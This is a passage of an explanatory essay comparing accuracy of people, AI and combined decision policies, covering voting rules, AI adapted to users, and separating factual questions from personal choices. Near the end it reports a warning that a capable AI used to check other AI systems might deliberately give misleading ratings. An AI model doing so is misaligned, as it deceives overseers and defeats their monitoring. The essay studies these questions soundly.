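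In a first round, 1,501 people always saw the AI's probability and made every decision. When the probability was 50%, which favored neither answer, people were correct about 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying the AI. Agarwal and colleagues used these results to design other policies and predict their performance, then tested five policies on new participants. They calculated how the AI would perform alone.

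| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | The AI's probability | 74.9% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | No probability for the individual statement | 74.7% |
| AI always | – | 73.3% |
| People always | One of three broad probability levels | 72.5% |
| People always | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People always | No probability for the individual statement | 68.9% |

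Dividing the decisions between people and the AI worked best. Showing people the AI's probabilities for the statements they judged made little difference, because the AI had low confidence on those statements and its probabilities added little information. Letting people make every decision, with the AI as an adviser, did 2.6 points worse than the best policy.

Agarwal and colleagues also worked out why people used the AI poorly. In their model, the person's evidence and the AI's evidence each have an exponent, as in Kong and colleagues' measure of trust, and an exponent of 1 means taking the evidence at face value. Participants gave the AI's evidence an exponent of 0.8, which is nearly right, but they were overconfident in their own evidence and gave it 1.6. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence alone would have raised accuracy by 1.7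 points, while correcting their slight neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1.

If chatbot users are similar, telling them to trust AI more addresses the wrong problem. Professionals may need different advice. In an earlier study of radiologists, the exponents were 0.26 for the AI and 0.87 for the radiologist, so the radiologists judged their own evidence fairly well and heavily discounted the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that amateurs overestimate their own ability but are more open to advice than professionals are, though this is a guess based on two quite different tasks.

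GPT-4o is an old model, so Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol and web search. Sol alone was right on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. The best policy still sent 13.9% of them to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but its predicted accuracy was only 86.7%. If people made every decision with Sol's advice, predicted accuracy would be 83.0%. They recruited no new participants, so these predictions assume that people respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024.

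Sol's true accuracy may be higher than 86.4%. The researchers checked 20 answers that the dataset marked as Sol's errors and found that the dataset was wrong or ambiguous for 12 of them. If that small sample is typical, only about 5% of Sol's answers were real mistakes, and people would have had even less to contribute.

### Separate answers and a fixed rule

The fourth arrangement hides the AI's answer from the person. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) had a person and an AI answer independently, then decided by majority vote. If the two agreed, their answer was final. If they disagreed, a second person who had seen neither answer broke the tie.

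Across ten datasets, on tasks such as skin cancer, fake videos and news headlines, the vote was on average 4.45 points more accurate than a person with AI advice. The least able third of people gained the most, at 8 points. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the second person, who breaks the tie, sided with the AI 71% of the time, while people who saw the AI's advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time. The second person does not have to admit a mistake, or even know that there is a disagreement.

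When the AI was wrong, the vote did worse than giving people the AI's advice. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answer in only 47% of disagreements, whereas people who received the advice kept their own right answer in 80%. Cases that mislead an AI often seem to mislead people too. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) likewise finds that combining independent answers seems to work only when the errors are unrelated.

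Berger and colleagues simulated the vote from the recorded answers of people who had worked alone, so nobody has yet shown that it works this well in a clinic. The vote also used a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, so a fairer comparison would have given the people who received advice a second opinion too.

A vote among two people and an AI can still be less accurate than the AI alone. The vote overrules the AI only when both people disagree with it, so voting helps only if two people who agree are more likely to be right than the AI is. If their errors are independent, two people who are each 80% accurate improve on an AI that is less than about 94% accurate, but two who are each 60% accurate improve only on an AI below about 69%. In one dataset, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time and the AI spotted them 87% of the time. If errors were independent there too, the vote would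 be right only about 70% of the time.

A rule can allow for such differences by giving some people's input more weight. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) combined AI predictions with reports from people, and in one version weighted the reports by each reporter's past performance. The combination detected fake accounts better than either source did alone.

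The choice of rule also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Campagner and colleagues discuss two rules for combining a person's diagnosis with an AI's. The first is to diagnose a disease only when both detect it, which avoids false alarms and can be more accurate when the disease is rare. The second is to diagnose it when either does, which catches more cases and can be more accurate when the disease is common. If missing the disease would be disastrous, the second rule may be better even when the disease is rare. Almost anyone can follow the rule "Get help if either you or the chatbot thinks this is urgent", though it will send some people to hospital unnecessarily.

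### Adapting the AI to the user

All of these arrangements leave the AI's answers unchanged. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) proposes changing the AI to suit the person who has the final word. The proposal starts from evidence that people lose trust in an AI that contradicts them when they feel sure, and then ignore it when they need its help.

In their model, a person who is confident always keeps their own answer. When they are unsure, they follow the AI with a probability equal to the share of their confident cases on which it agrees with them. So if the AI disagrees with someone on 30% of the cases they feel sure about, they will follow it on only 70% of the others.

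Amin and colleagues trained two AI models: an aligned model that learned to give the answers people give when they are confident, and a complementary model that learned to give correct answers where people are unsure. For each case, the system shows the answer of whichever model is more confident. On pictures of dogs and everyday objects, the two models were only 61.7% and 61.0% accurate alone, compared with 69.9% for a standard model, but each needs to do well only on the pictures where its answer is shown. Team accuracy was 75.1% with the combination and 69.1% with the standard model.

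The team results come from simulated people who behaved as the model assumes. The researchers also stopped training the AI models early, at about human accuracy, so that the person would have something to contribute. Even so, the combined system was right 82.6% of the time without the person, 7.5 percentage points more often than the team. Anyone who cared only about accuracy would leave the person out, so the proposal makes sense mainly where a person must decide for some other reason.

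A more troubling problem is that the aligned model also learns people's mistakes. In Amin and colleagues' model this does no harm, since a confident person would not have listened anyway. But real people sometimes change their minds, and the shopper who was sure that two 20% discounts make 40% would get a chatbot trained to agree. The method's advantage also shrinks as people's confident answers become less accurate, so it is much better suited to an expert who knows their own limits than to a confident novice.

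### The case for letting the AI decide

The override rule shows that letting a person overrule an AI will usually do more harm than good if the AI is right more often and the person cannot tell which of its answers are wrong. The MIT calculation puts the loss from giving people the final say over GPT-5.6 Sol at 3.4 points. The harm often falls on other people. If a patient's cancer went untreated because a reviewer overrode a correct result, it would be little comfort to the patient that a human made the decision.

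The argument for automation is good when the AI's accuracy was measured on the job it will actually do, but often it wasn't. The models in the Oxford trial did much better on complete written cases than in conversation, and users would still have to describe the problem even if the AI had the final word. This objection weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in conversation nearly twice as often as participants named one. It is unknown how often GPT-4o would have been right if it had been forced to give a single answer.

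Users may also know something that the AI does not. Campagner and colleagues use the psychologist Paul Meehl's term "broken leg" for cases in which a person correctly spots an exception that an algorithm has missed. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight without accounting for the leg he has just broken. But people also see exceptions where there are none, and a user who can overrule the AI may act on those too. It is often safer for the user to tell the AI the fact it is missing and let it answer again. This uses the person's knowledge without relying on them to work out what follows from it, although current models do not always make good use of information they receive late.

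A different objection is that people have a right to make decisions about their own lives, including bad ones. Competent adults have the final word on their own treatment. They can refuse an operation that would probably help them, and a more accurate AI does not change that. But this right covers only decisions about one's own life, so it does not entitle a radiologist to misread a patient's scan.

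Somebody also has to answer for errors. Berger and colleagues point out that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can bear legal and ethical responsibility. This is a reason to name a responsible person or organization, but they need not decide every case. A hospital can answer for an automated system if it checks samples of the results, investigates complaints and can switch the system off. Making an untrained employee sign off on each decision may undermine accountability, because the employee takes the blame for mistakes they had no means of catching.

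Jain and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable AI used to check other AI systems might deliberately give misleading ratings, and that good results on past cases would be weak evidence that it will not. They also write that if AI alone consistently outperforms human-AI teams, there is little reason to keep humans in most decisions. That goes too far, because patients have a right to refuse treatment and someone must answer for mistakes even when AI is more accurate.

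### Questions of fact and choices

Much of the disagreement about who should decide comes from treating a decision as a single question. Suppose someone with a bad knee asks a chatbot whether to have an operation. How likely the operation is to relieve the pain and how often it goes wrong are questions of fact, on which the patient's opinion deserves no special weight. But the patient should decide whether less pain is worth six weeks away from work. If the AI answers only "yes, have the operation", it settles both kinds of question, and the patient can't disagree about the trade-off without seeming to dispute the facts.

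The two can be hard to separate because many apparently factual answers contain a judgment about acceptable risk. Suppose two people with mild chest pain each have a 0.5% chance of a heart attack. One thinks missing a heart attack would be 1,000 times as bad as a wasted evening in hospital, so they should go to hospital whenever the chance is above about 0.1%. The other is very old, dreads hospitals and puts the ratio at 100, so their threshold is about 1% and they should stay at home. The AI could be right about the 0.5% and still give one of them the wrong advice. Doctors also apply their own ratio when they write an answer key for the right level of care.

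On questions of fact, the final word should go to whichever person, AI or combination has the best record on similar cases, measured using the descriptions that real users give. Choices should stay with the person who has to live with the result. Jain and colleagues frame this in terms of accuracy, since people are right by definition about what they want. An AI may become good at predicting what someone would choose, but it still has to ask them when the situation is new.

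People can only choose well if they have the facts right. A patient who refuses an operation because they wrongly believe it is usually fatal has not weighed the pain against the actual risk. The AI should set out the likely results of each option before it asks for a preference, and correct a factual mistake even if the user is attached to it. After that, it should accept the user's choice, even if it expects that choice to be a poor one.

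The same division could improve how AI agents ask for approval. The agent could ask the bookkeeper, "Do you still need last year's invoices?" instead of showing them a line of code.
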